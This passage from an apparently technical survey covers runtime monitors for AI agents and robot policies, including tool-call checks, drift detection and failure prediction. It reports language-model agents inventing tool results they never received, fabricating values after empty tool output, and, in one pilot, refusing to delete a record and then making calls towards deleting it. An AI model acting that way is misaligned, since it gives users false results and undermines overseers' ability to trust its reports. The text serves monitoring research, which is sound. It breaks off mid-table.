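Using the final layer may explain part of the weakness. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained simple linear detectors on activations from different layers of 18 models. Most reached an AUROC above 0.80, and the middle to late layers worked best. The errors included wrong values of the correct type, as in the Manchester request. Many detectors still scored above 0.75 when tested on types of error they hadn't been trained on. This suggests that the activations carry a fairly general sign of a wrong call,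 although each model contributed only 750 examples, few of which contained the rarer types of error.

### Results of calls that never ran

A check on tool calls has nothing to inspect if the agent skips the call and invents the result. Gurram measured how often this happened in 13 models given simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. A rule marked a run as fabricated if the agent had received no tool output but its final answer reported a tool's result or a completed action. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are low estimates, because the rule found only about two-thirds of the cases that a language-model judge identified.

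Much of the fabrication came from the way the harness read the model's output. Suppose a model writes a request for the weather in Mumbai and, without waiting for the result, adds a final answer of 31°C. Gurram's harness gave priority to the final answer, so it would end the run without making the request, and the user would receive the invented temperature. Another harness could stop the model after the request, run the tool and return the real temperature, even if the model had the same tendency to write ahead.

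This sequence was typical. Of 469 runs in which a proprietary model made no tool call, 462 contained both a requested action and a final answer in one output. The interface also affected whether a model used its tools at all. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with Gurram's harness and in 93.5% with the model's built-in format for tool calls. A fabrication rate therefore describes a model together with its harness, and a developer who changes either has to measure the rate again.

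A validator can catch such claims by comparing the answer with a record of the calls that ran. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the harness signs a receipt for every call, using a key that the model can't access. The validator flags any answer that refers to a call without a receipt. In tests, this caught 94.2% of fabricated references to tools and took less than 15 milliseconds per answer. Basu created the test cases by inserting false references into correct answers, but an agent's own fabrications may be less explicit.

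A receipt is less helpful when the call ran but returned nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call tools that always failed. When the tool reported an error, the model never invented a value or gave a false reason for not answering. When the tool reported "ok" but had blacked out the requested value, the model did one or the other in 45.3% of cases. Instructing the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded reduced the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87%, and a validator can read that statement automatically.

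### Valid calls that make no progress

An agent can also get stuck while all its calls are valid. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, describe an agent that had to calculate the average profit from a file. It found the correct number early, then kept reading the same file and repeating the calculation until it reached the ten-turn limit. They call this operational hallucination because the agent's actions no longer fit the state of the task.

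Checking each call separately can't detect an agent stuck repeating the same call, because the tool exists, the arguments are valid and the file is there every time. The validator needs a history of calls to detect the repetition. Yu and colleagues flag a run after three identical calls in a row. By this rule, one of seven models got stuck on the profit task and three got stuck when asked to delete a patient's record. Each model ran each task only once, so these results show that the failure occurs but not how common it is.

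Another error in the same pilot was that four of the seven models said they would not delete the record, then made tool calls towards deleting it. A single call does not reveal this error, so a validator would have to compare the calls with the earlier refusal.

A check that counts only consecutive identical calls misses an agent that alternates between two useless actions. The coding system in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) fingerprints each call's tool name and arguments and looks for repeats among the last 20 calls. This can cause false alarms, since an agent may have good reason to rerun a test after editing the code. It also misses repeats with trivial differences, such as an extra comment in a script.

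*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the false alarm on the repeated test by counting a repeat only if both the call and its result are the same as before. The validator therefore can't identify the first useless repeat until the call has run. By this definition, the small model Qwen3-8B repeated itself in 29.0% of tasks when it could see its full history, and in 57.3% when the harness summarized older steps to save space.

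Repeats are a warning sign but not proof of failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of runs with a repeat and in 12% of runs without one, but difficult tasks may cause both the repeats and the failures. A validator that stopped the agent at the first repeat would interrupt more successes than failures, since just over half of the runs with a repeat succeeded.

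## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and gradual drift

The checks on robot movements and tool calls compare an action with the state of the world. A validator can also compare the policy's input with the training data, which requires neither a map of the room nor a list of valid tools. This check can give a warning before the policy makes an error, although an unusual input does not always lead to one.

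### How far one picture is from the training data

Comparing pictures pixel by pixel works badly because a slight movement of the camera changes almost every pixel. Detectors therefore compare features, the numbers that a neural network computes from a picture. A real network produces hundreds or thousands of features, but this example uses two. Suppose one measures the brightness of the shelf and the other that of the floor, and both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training pictures.

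The two usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. A picture at (2, 2), with a bright shelf and a bright floor, is then fairly ordinary. A picture at (2, −2), with a bright shelf above a dark floor, is strange, though both pictures are 2.8 units from the mean. The Mahalanobis distance D takes the correlation into account:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of features, μ is the training mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For two features scaled as above, with correlation r, the formula becomes

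D² = (x₁² + x₂² − 2r·x₁x₂) / (1 − r²)

This gives a distance of 2.1 for the picture at (2, 2) and 6.3 for the picture at (2, −2).

The formula works well if the training features follow a single normal distribution. For image classifiers, the usual version computes the distance to the mean of every class and keeps the smallest. *MahaVar* (2026) states that this version assumes each class is normally distributed and all classes share one covariance matrix. Real features often violate these assumptions. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that the length of the feature vector varies strongly between and within classes, and that this makes detection worse. The remedy is to scale every vector to length 1 before computing the distance.

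*How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) points out that the nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud. Suppose one feature measures daylight and the other lamplight. Daytime training pictures cluster around (8, 2) and night ones around (2, 8), all within 1 unit of their cluster's centre. With equal numbers of each, the overall mean is (5, 5). A picture taken at dusk might have exactly these features. Its Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean would be 0, the lowest possible, even though the nearest training picture is more than 3 units away.

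*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales each picture's feature vector to length 1 and measures its distance to the k-th nearest training picture. With k above 1, a single odd training picture can't make a strange input look familiar. To set a threshold, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the same distance for every picture in a reference set. With 1,000 reference pictures and a target of 1% false alarms, the threshold is the 990th smallest distance. The method must store the features of the whole reference set, and it becomes less reliable with very many features because the distances between points become more alike.

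Both distances work only if unfamiliar inputs have unusual features. If the network gives a carton in mirrored foil nearly the same features as a plain grey one, neither distance will reveal the difference.

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a robot that checks two pictures per second would raise a false alarm every 50 seconds on average. To reduce these false alarms, *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) combines evidence from several inputs. Detecting gradual drift also requires combining inputs, because each picture may look normal on its own.

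### Comparing two windows of data

A two-window test compares a set of recent inputs with a reference set from normal operation. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = ‖ mean of φ(r) in the recent window − mean of φ(r) in the reference window ‖²

Here r stands for the features of one input, and φ converts them into a list of numbers. The choice of φ determines which changes the test can detect. Suppose the reference readings are −1 and 1, and the recent ones are −3 and 3. With φ(r) = r, both means are 0, so the MMD is 0 and the test misses the change. With φ(r) = (r, r²), the means are (0, 1) and (0, 9), so MMD² is 64.

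Common choices of φ have infinitely many terms, which lets the test detect any kind of difference if there are enough data. A program can compute MMD² without writing out these terms, using only the similarity between pairs of inputs. It adds the average similarity within each window and subtracts twice the average similarity between the windows.

Even two windows from the same distribution differ slightly by chance. To measure how much, one can pool the two windows, split the pool at random many times, and compute the MMD for each split. The test raises an alarm if the actual MMD exceeds, say, 99% of those from the random splits.

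Short windows give noisy averages, and long ones take time to fill with new data. In the real-robot part of *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, an MMD test needed a reference of 30 runs, more than were available before the change, so the reference included runs from after it. The test never raised an alarm for three of the four policies. Detecting slow drift also requires a fixed reference. If the reference moves just behind the recent window, the test compares December with November and may find little difference, even though both differ from September.

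### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) rule, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control, needs no window. It keeps a running sum S of deviations from normal:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

The reading at time t, xₜ, is measured in standard deviations above the normal mean. Subtracting the allowance k makes the sum S tend towards 0 under normal conditions, and the maximum keeps it from going negative. The validator raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h.

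Suppose the warehouse records the average darkness of its pictures each day, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, and the lamps dim on day 3.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading x | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Sum S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

No reading reaches 2 standard deviations, so checking each day separately against the usual limit of 3 raises no alarm. The sum exceeds its limit on day 9.

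The best k depends on the expected size of the shift. Suppose the mean rises from 0 to δ while the standard deviation stays at 1. The log-likelihood ratio measures how much better the new distribution explains a reading x than the old one:

x²/2 − (x − δ)²/2 = δ(x − δ/2)

Adding up these ratios is equivalent to CUSUM with k = δ/2, apart from the constant factor δ, so an allowance of 0.5 is right for a shift of one standard deviation. According to *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection* (2025), CUSUM is optimal if the distribution after the change is known, but in a warehouse, nobody knows in advance how dim the lamps will get.

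### False alarms against delay

*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines the average run length to false alarm as the expected number of readings before an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of readings from the change to the alarm, which is seven in the example, counting both day 3 and day 9. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), Gary Lorden formulated the tradeoff between the two mathematically in 1971. His problem was to find the rule with the smallest worst-case delay among all rules with at least a chosen average run length to false alarm.

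JMP, a maker of statistics software, gives average run lengths for CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, and for a check that raises an alarm at any single reading beyond 3 standard deviations. Both methods detect shifts in either direction.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Single-reading check | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
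| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

After a shift of 1, the sum rises by an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per reading, so it takes about ten readings to reach 5. After a shift of 0.25, the sum still tends to fall, so an alarm requires a chance run of high readings. For a shift of 3, the single-reading check is slightly faster, so it can make sense to use both.

The time a run length covers depends on how often readings arrive. An average of 465 readings between false alarms is more than a year at one reading a day, but less than four minutes at two readings a second.

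An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund shows the effect of the limit h. For a sum that watches one direction, the average number of readings before an alarm is about

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

where Δ is the shift minus k, and b is h + 1.166. Watching both directions halves the time to a false alarm. For k = 0.5, this gives:

| Limit h | Readings between false alarms | Delay after a shift of 1 |
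|---|---|---|
| 4 | 169 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 469 | 10.3 |
| 8 | about 9,600 | 16.3 |

Raising the limit from 4 to 8 roughly doubles the delay but makes false alarms more than 50 times rarer. But the false-alarm column gives averages, and actual times vary widely. In a simulation by SigmaXL, another software company, a limit of 4.77 gave an average of about 370 readings before a false alarm but a median of 255.

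Gradual drift takes longer to detect than a sudden shift of the same final size. Suppose the average brightness of the pictures falls by 0.02 standard deviations per day. The shift takes 25 days to reach the allowance of 0.5. Ignoring random variation, the sum then takes another 22 days to exceed 5, so the alarm comes on day 47, when the shift is 0.94. Random variation usually brings the alarm somewhat earlier.

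The calculations assume independent, normally distributed readings, but camera frames are not independent. One smear on the lens affects hundreds of frames in a row and can push the sum over its limit.

Cai and Koutsoukos tested a CUSUM detector in a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. One network, trained with little or no rain, estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images. A second network learned to reproduce the training images, and its error on a new image measured how unfamiliar that image was. The detector made ten reproductions of each image, combined the evidence from their errors, and added it up over time. In 92 of 200 episodes, the rain slowly increased beyond the training range. The detector raised very few false alarms, and its average detection delay was less than 20 frames, or one second.

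This is close to a best case, because Cai and Koutsoukos searched for settings that gave fewer than two false alarms and an average delay below 25 frames. Harmless details could also raise the detector's score. In one episode without heavy rain, the score rose as the car approached a speed-limit sign that the second network reproduced poorly. Weighting each part of the image by its influence on the distance estimate reduced this effect.

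### Raising an alarm only for harmful change

If episode outcomes are available, a validator can apply CUSUM to the failures themselves. Suppose the carton robot normally fails on 4% of picks and its owner wants to detect a rise to 9%. Each failure then adds ln(0.09/0.04) = 0.81 to the sum, and each success adds ln(0.91/0.96) = −0.053. A limit of ln(1,000) = 6.9 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 picks between false alarms. After the rise to 9%, the sum grows by an average of 0.024 per pick, so an alarm takes roughly 280 picks, during which the robot fails about 14 more times than it would have at the old rate.

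Someone may have to check each outcome, which takes time. Lamaakal and colleagues check only a random sample of recent cases and calculate a cautious upper limit on the current error rate. If the limit exceeds what the operator tolerates, the system stops acting on its own and hands over control. The sample has to be random because checking only suspicious cases would distort the estimate. A small sample also leaves much uncertainty. Two errors in 50 checks are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12% at 95% confidence, and a limit that has to hold throughout monitoring is higher.

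*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses correct answers to give each new case a strangeness score, such as the difference between the predicted and true values. The case's p-value is the share of scores, among the calibration cases and the new case, that are at least as large as its own. The p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed, but small ones become common if the errors grow.

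The method accumulates evidence like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. One possible bet on small p-values multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p after each case, where p is that case's p-value. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the expected stake stays the same and the process is a martingale. If 13 cases in a row have a p-value of 0.05, the stake grows to 1.45¹³, or about 125. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches c is at most 1/c if nothing has changed. With an alarm at 100, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues.

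This test would also raise an alarm at many harmless changes in the inputs, so WATCH weights the calibration cases. Suppose dim pictures made up 10% of the calibration set but make up 40% of recent pictures. Each dim calibration picture then gets a weight of 4, and each bright one gets a weight of 2/3, so a score typical of dim pictures no longer looks unusual. WATCH gets the weights from a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. The weighted test raises an alarm if the new scores still look unusual after this adjustment, either because the correct answers for the same inputs have changed or because the inputs are too different from the old data.

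Prinster and colleagues added a harmless shift to a stream of medical spending data. The ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms, while the weighted one did not. When the correct answers changed instead, the weighted martingale needed an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect the change, depending on the dataset. The sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537 to 803 under the same 1% limit on false alarms. The advantage was smaller under a weaker requirement, which was an average of 20,000 cases between false alarms. Versions of the two methods designed for that requirement needed 102 to 156 and 111 to 193 cases, respectively, and were about equally fast on data from a bicycle-sharing scheme.

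WATCH defines harm more narrowly than Podkopaev and Ramdas, who look for a rise in the average error. If dim pictures become four times as common, the carton robot's failure rate rises because it has always failed more often in dim light. The weights can account for this rise, so WATCH may raise no alarm. WATCH also needs the correct answer for each case, which is hard to define for a robot that could lift a carton in many ways.

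Correlated camera frames are a problem here too. Prinster and colleagues corrected an earlier version of their theory by adding the condition that the order of past cases must not help predict the next one. Consecutive frames violate this condition because each closely resembles the one before. The correction does not affect their experiments.

### A validator that keeps learning

Detecting a harmful change does not correct a validator's scores if they have become unreliable. The validator in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* corrects its scores using episode outcomes, without first testing whether conditions have changed.

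Before deployment, a small network learns from 140 episodes to estimate, at every policy call, whether the episode will fail. Its inputs are the policy's activations and the share of the time limit that has passed. During operation, everything except the last layer stays fixed. This layer computes the score θ·z, where z contains 130 numbers, mostly from the layer before it, and θ contains a weight for each. After every episode, the validator chooses the θ that minimizes

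Σ ρⁿ · mean (y − θ·z)² + a‖θ − θ₀‖²

The sum runs over all episodes so far, and the mean runs over the policy calls in each episode. The outcome y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and n is the number of episodes since that episode. With ρ = 0.999, older episodes gradually lose influence. The last term keeps θ near its original value θ₀ while there are few outcomes. The full formula also has a small term for numerical stability. The validator computes this from running totals, so it stores no episodes. A separate rule adjusts the alarm threshold after successful episodes.

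The simulations ran the VLA policy SmolVLA on robot-arm tasks from the LIBERO collection. The main drifts were dimmer light, recoloured objects, a moved camera, worn hardware, and changes to light and objects together. Recoloured walls served as a benign change. In the main set of tasks, moving the camera by 3 cm and 3 degrees raised the failure rate from 26% to 47%, while recolouring the walls raised it only to 27%. Each condition began suddenly and lasted 60 episodes, so the experiments tested adaptation to a changed environment more than detection of a slow change.

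The table shows the AUROC for ranking failed episodes above successful ones of the same task, starting with the 21st episode after each change. "Reset" is a validator that retrains on recent episodes when an MMD test detects drift. "Novelty" is the Mahalanobis distance to successful episodes from before the drift and uses no later outcomes.

| Test set | Frozen | Updated | Reset | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
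| Ten long tasks (main test) | 0.707 | 0.736 | 0.656 | 0.663 |
| Ten goals in one kitchen | 0.698 | 0.748 | 0.672 | 0.805 |
| LIBERO-Plus (other changes) | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.759 | 0.796 |
| Spatial tasks, new scenes | 0.719 | 0.752 | 0.671 | 0.756 |
| Spatial tasks, policy fine-tuned by the researchers | 0.663 | 0.656 | 0.632 | 0.629 |

Updating the validator raised its score on four of the five test sets, by 0.02 to 0.05. On the main test, the 95% confidence interval for the gain just reaches zero. With the policy the researchers fine-tuned themselves, the updated validator scored 0.008 lower than the frozen one, a difference well within the margin of error.

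Novelty was the best of the four on the kitchen tasks and very slightly the best on the spatial tasks with new scenes. But it did worse than the frozen validator on the main test and worst of all with the fine-tuned policy. Distance from familiar data can therefore predict failure well, but it was not reliable in every setting.

The resetting validator scored below the frozen one on all five test sets. Retraining on recent episodes discards what the validator learned from earlier ones. Detection also takes time, with the MMD test raising its alarm a median of 17 episodes after the change on the tasks the researchers used to design the method.

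The real-robot test used 434 recorded runs of four VLA policies on SO-101 robot arms. Each validator started with 15 runs of one task. The recordings later switched to another task or policy version, with no signal to the validator. Pooled over the four policies, the AUROC after the switch was 0.536 for the frozen validator and 0.656 for the updated one. Resetting the validator when drift was detected gave 0.543. Resetting it at the actual time of the switch, which was supplied to it, gave 0.613.

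The updated validator scored higher than the frozen one for every policy, by 0.064 to 0.163. Both scored 0.53 in the first ten runs after a switch, but in runs 21 to 30 the updated validator scored 0.71 and the frozen one 0.51. Even the pooled value of 0.656 means that a successful run scored higher than a failed one in about a third of comparisons. Each switch also replaced the policy's weights, so these runs do not show how well the validator would work on a real robot as lamps dim or a gripper wears.

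Updating can worsen the validator's performance when conditions stay the same. Before the switch, the updated validator's AUROC averaged 0.56 on the real runs, compared with 0.62 for the frozen one. The method also depends on reliable outcomes. On the real runs, reversing a fifth of the outcomes lowered the AUROC by 0.036, and removing half of them lowered it by 0.060. If an alarm stops the robot, the validator gets no data on whether that episode would have succeeded. In simulation, stopping half of the episodes that triggered an alarm lowered the AUROC by at most 0.019.

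## Detecting failure from the policy's actions and internal activations

Unfamiliar inputs and failures do not always coincide, so a validator can detect failure more directly by using what the policy computes from its input. Some methods compare successive action chunks, which should agree if events go as the policy predicted. Others measure how widely the policy's possible actions vary, sometimes together with how unfamiliar the input is. Still others train a small network to recognize failure from the policy's activations.

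A good policy can have more than one correct action, which complicates any method that treats disagreement among actions as a warning sign. Suppose a post stands between the carton robot's gripper and a carton, and the gripper can pass it 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right. Because the policy generates each chunk from random noise, 32 requests for the next chunk might produce 16 routes to the left and 16 to the right. Once the gripper has moved left, all 32 routes pass on the left. The policy is sound in both cases, but its proposed positions differ by up to 20 cm before the gripper moves to one side.

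### Comparing successive action chunks

Policies usually predict a chunk of actions, and the robot executes only the first part before the next prediction. In Agia and colleagues' experiments, a chunk contains 16 actions and the robot executes the first 4 or 8. The remaining actions cover the same moments as the start of the next chunk. The two predictions should roughly agree if the movement went as expected, so repeated disagreement suggests erratic behaviour.

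Their validator, Sentinel, first appeared in 2024. One half of it, called STAC, measures the disagreement in three steps:

1. At every policy call, it samples 32 or 256 chunks, depending on the task, and keeps the part that overlaps with the samples from the previous call.
2. It computes a statistical distance between the two sets of samples, for example the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) used in drift detection.
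3. It adds the distance to a running total and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold derived from successful episodes.

With MMD, the distance D at each call is the sum of the average similarities within the two sets minus twice the average similarity between them. In the post example, two chunks have a similarity of 1 if they pass on the same side and 0 otherwise. While the policy is undecided, each set is half left and half right, so D = 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. When the policy settles on the left, D = 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If it later switches completely to the right, D = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. A sound policy therefore finishes with a total of 0.5, and each complete switch after settling adds 2, so five switches add 10. Successful calibration episodes also include choosing a side, so the threshold allows for it.

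STAC needs no failed episodes for calibration. Agia and colleagues used 50 successful episodes per simulated task and 10 on a physical robot. Sampling many chunks adds little time with the small policies they tested, because a graphics processor can generate the samples in parallel. It adds more time with large VLA policies. In *SAFE*, generating ten samples instead of one took 1.52 times as long with π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and 2.21 times as long with a variant called π0-FAST.

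A policy that steadily does the wrong thing produces consistent chunks, so STAC tends to miss it. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress. The model receives a video of the episode so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It generates questions about the motion, answers them, and outputs "ok" or "failure". Agia and colleagues queried it twice per episode, and GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to reply. Sentinel raises an alarm if either STAC or the vision-language model flags a failure.

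On a box-closing task, GPT-4o flagged every successful episode as a failure when it had only one image, compared with 9% of them when it had the video.

The table gives the miss rate followed by the false-alarm rate, both by episode.

| Test | STAC | Vision-language model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, mostly erratic failures | 1% / 6% | 23% / 9% | 0% / 13% |
| Closing a box, mostly steady failures | 35% / 3% | 12% / 11% | 4% / 14% |
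| Covering an object, mostly steady failures | 88% / 7% | 15% / 7% | 12% / 11% |
| Pushing a chair, physical robot | 20% / 10% | 10% / 0% | 0% / 10% |

The detector's two halves catch different failures, but their combined false alarm rate is close to the sum of their separate rates. The chair test had only ten failures and ten successes, so one episode changes the miss rate or the false alarm rate by ten percentage points.

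The results also depend on choosing the right vision-language model for each task. Agia and colleagues used GPT-4o for closing the box and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for covering the object. With video, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 95% of the successful covering episodes, and Claude wrongly flagged 65% of the successful box closings. Using either model for both tasks would have produced many false alarms, though both models date from 2024.

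When the failures were erratic and the boxes had unfamiliar sizes, STAC raised its alarm after an average of 14.7 seconds, compared with 21.0 for the vision-language model, GPT-4o. These times come from recorded episodes, so they probably exclude the wait for GPT-4o's reply.

The same test shows the advantage of examining actions as well as inputs. The policy still succeeded with 41% of the unfamiliar boxes. Three detectors that measured only how unfamiliar the input was flagged all of these successes, while STAC flagged 7%.

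STAC is less effective when the robot executes few actions between policy calls. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, it caught 95% of failures when the robot executed eight actions per call, but only 61% with two actions per call, because successive predictions were too similar.

### Later comparisons with STAC

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) compared a running total of scores with a sum of only the most recent ones. Failed episodes often last until the timeout, so their running totals can grow larger even if the policy is no more erratic at any given moment. Summing only the recent scores led to much earlier alarms, although the running total was sometimes more accurate. The running total did best on tasks where failures lasted much longer than successes, and Römer and colleagues conclude that it recognizes failed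 episodes mainly by their length.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by comparing single chunks. Its action chunk consistency (ACC) score compares the positions of the robot's hand where two successive chunks overlap. For each spatial axis, it divides the average difference by the range of movement in the new chunk, then averages the three results. A 2 cm difference thus counts as 0.5 in a 4 cm movement but only 0.05 in a 40 cm movement, which makes the score more sensitive during precise work.

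Smoothing the score prevents a single change of plan from causing an alarm. Each smoothed score is 0.9 times the previous smoothed score plus 0.1 times the new raw score. For example, if the gripper has barely moved, one random draw may go left and the next may go right. That disagreement has a weight of only 0.1, and the smoothed score falls again once the gripper is clearly on one side and the following chunks agree.

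Seligmann and colleagues compared ACC with STAC on six real-world tasks, each with two VLA policies, π0.5 and X-VLA. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes how the share of correct alarms changes as the threshold is lowered to catch more failures. A perfect score is 1. ACC scored higher in nine of the twelve task–policy combinations, even though STAC used 32 samples per call. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that alters familiar tasks, STAC scored slightly higher than ACC with X-VLA (1.00 against 0.96) but much lower with π0.5 (0.45 against 0.75).

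They suggest that ACC works better when a policy has to choose between routes, because it ignores routes that the policy sampled but did not take. Their data support this only weakly. In one of the six tasks, which involved cups, the demonstrations showed several ways to proceed. The two methods were almost equally accurate on that task, though ACC detected failures earlier with X-VLA.

### Requiring both novelty and uncertainty

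Römer and colleagues' validator, FIPER, raises an alarm only when both the input is unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain. Policies can often handle unfamiliar images, and uncertainty can rise briefly in successful episodes, so using either sign alone would cause many false alarms.

The novelty score uses random network distillation. Two networks receive the policy's embedding of the current observation, which is the list of numbers that its encoder computes mainly from the camera images. The target network keeps its random initial weights. The predictor network learns, from successful episodes, to reproduce the target's output. The score is

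novelty = ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖

where x is the embedding. The predictor learns to match the target only on embeddings like those in its training data, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar input.

The uncertainty score is called action-chunk entropy. FIPER samples between 30 and 256 chunks, depending on the task, and examines each future step separately. It divides the space of possible hand positions into cells and computes

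E = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of samples in a cell and the sum runs over all occupied cells. It then adds up E over the steps of the chunk.

At the post, half of the 32 samples are in a cell on the left and half in a cell on the right, so the entropy E is 1 bit. Suppose a confused policy instead places four samples in each of eight cells, evenly spaced from 10 cm left to 10 cm right. Its entropy is 3 bits. Variance would rank the two policies in the wrong order, at 100 cm² for the sound one and 43 cm² for the confused one. Entropy still reflects the sound policy's choice of side, falling from 1 bit to 0 when the policy settles on the left. FIPER tolerates the higher entropy before that choice if the picture of the post is familiar. If the post is new to the policy, both scores may be high and FIPER may raise a false alarm.

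Entropy does not always detect failure better than variance. *SAFE* tested both on VLA policies, with ten samples per call. On tasks the detectors were not trained on, the average AUROC was 0.694 for an entropy score that groups similar actions and 0.708 for plain variance.

FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues published in 2025, uses only the observation. According to Römer and colleagues, it trains a generative model to turn random noise into embeddings typical of successful episodes. To score a new embedding, it runs the transformation backwards and takes the squared length of the resulting noise vector. An unfamiliar embedding tends to give a longer vector than a familiar one. Like FIPER, FAIL-Detect needs no failed episodes.

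Römer and colleagues tested these methods on three simulated and two real-world tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm, so random guessing gives 0.5. The alarm time is a fraction of the maximum episode length, averaged over the failures caught.

| Method | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Alarm time |
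|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty alone | 11% | 55% | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Entropy alone | 8% | 44% | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Alarm if either is high | 7% | 57% | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| FIPER (both must be high) | 8–9% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| FAIL-Detect's score | 45% | 16% | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| STAC | 48% | 17% | 0.68 | 0.42 |

FIPER has the highest balanced accuracy, but it interrupts about a third of successful episodes. A stricter type of threshold reduced its false-alarm rate to 16%, about the same as for STAC and FAIL-Detect's score. At that rate, FIPER missed 28% of failures, while the other two missed at least 45%. Its alarms also came later, at 0.47 of the maximum episode length. Waiting for two signs therefore improves accuracy but delays the alarm.

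The same caution applies to tasks with several valid routes. On the three simulated tasks, where such choices are common, STAC caught 9%, 35% and 49% of failures, while entropy alone caught 76%, 84% and 99%. But entropy raised false alarms on 39% to 57% of successes, compared with 4% to 14% for STAC. Their balanced accuracy was equal on one task, pushing the T-shaped block. STAC's misses may come from the jump in its score when a policy settles on a route. For example, if successful episodes contain jumps of 0.5, the threshold has to allow for them, so a failing policy whose plans shift by 0.04 in each of ten calls stays below it.

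FIPER learns only from successful episodes, but Römer and colleagues chose the threshold type and the number of recent scores to add up by comparing results on the test episodes, including failures. They did this for every method. An operator without failed episodes would have to guess these settings and might get worse results.

### Learning to recognize failure in the activations

*SAFE* detects failures from the activations of a VLA policy's last layer, just before the policy converts them into an action. In a two-dimensional plot of these activations, failures from different tasks fell in the same region, which suggested that one detector could serve many tasks. *SAFE* trains a small network on successful and failed episodes to convert the activations into a failure score. One version scores each step separately and adds up the scores. Another keeps a memory of earlier steps and produces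 a new score at each step. Each version takes less than a millisecond per policy call, under 1% of the policy's own computing time.

The training labels apply only to whole episodes, so every step of a failed episode counts as a failure, including the good steps before the mistake. The physical robot data consisted of 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. Every experiment kept some tasks out of the training set to compare seen and unseen tasks.

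Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, the version of the learned detector that adds up its scores had an AUROC of 0.814 on seen tasks and 0.780 on unseen ones. The version with a memory reached 0.823 and 0.770. FAIL-Detect's score, which for this test was trained on both successful and failed episodes, fell from 0.797 to 0.710. A simple nearest-neighbour distance, also using both successes and failures, fell from 0.813 to 0.739. The learned detector had almost no advantage on seen tasks but a clearer one on unseen tasks. STAC's results varied more between policies. On unseen tasks, it had the best AUROC of all methods with π0-FAST (0.853) but was no better than guessing with π0 (0.479).

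*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* addresses the incorrect step labels. It also trains on whole-episode outcomes, but it does not treat every step of a failed episode as bad. Instead, it compares the highest score in a failed episode with the highest score in a successful one:

loss = max(0, m − highest failed score + highest successful score)

The margin m is the desired difference. With m = 0.5 and peaks of 0.7 and 0.4, the loss is 0.2, so training pushes the peaks further apart. A second term finds the steepest rise in a failed episode's score and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. The detector can therefore learn roughly when an episode went wrong without anyone labeling the moment.

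Better labels raised balanced accuracy by almost 20 points with both OpenVLA and π0, compared with an otherwise identical detector that treated every step of a failed episode as bad. The table gives balanced accuracy on seen tasks, then on unseen ones. In the table, "SAFE" is the version that adds up its scores.

| Policy and tasks | STAC | Action-chunk entropy | SAFE | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
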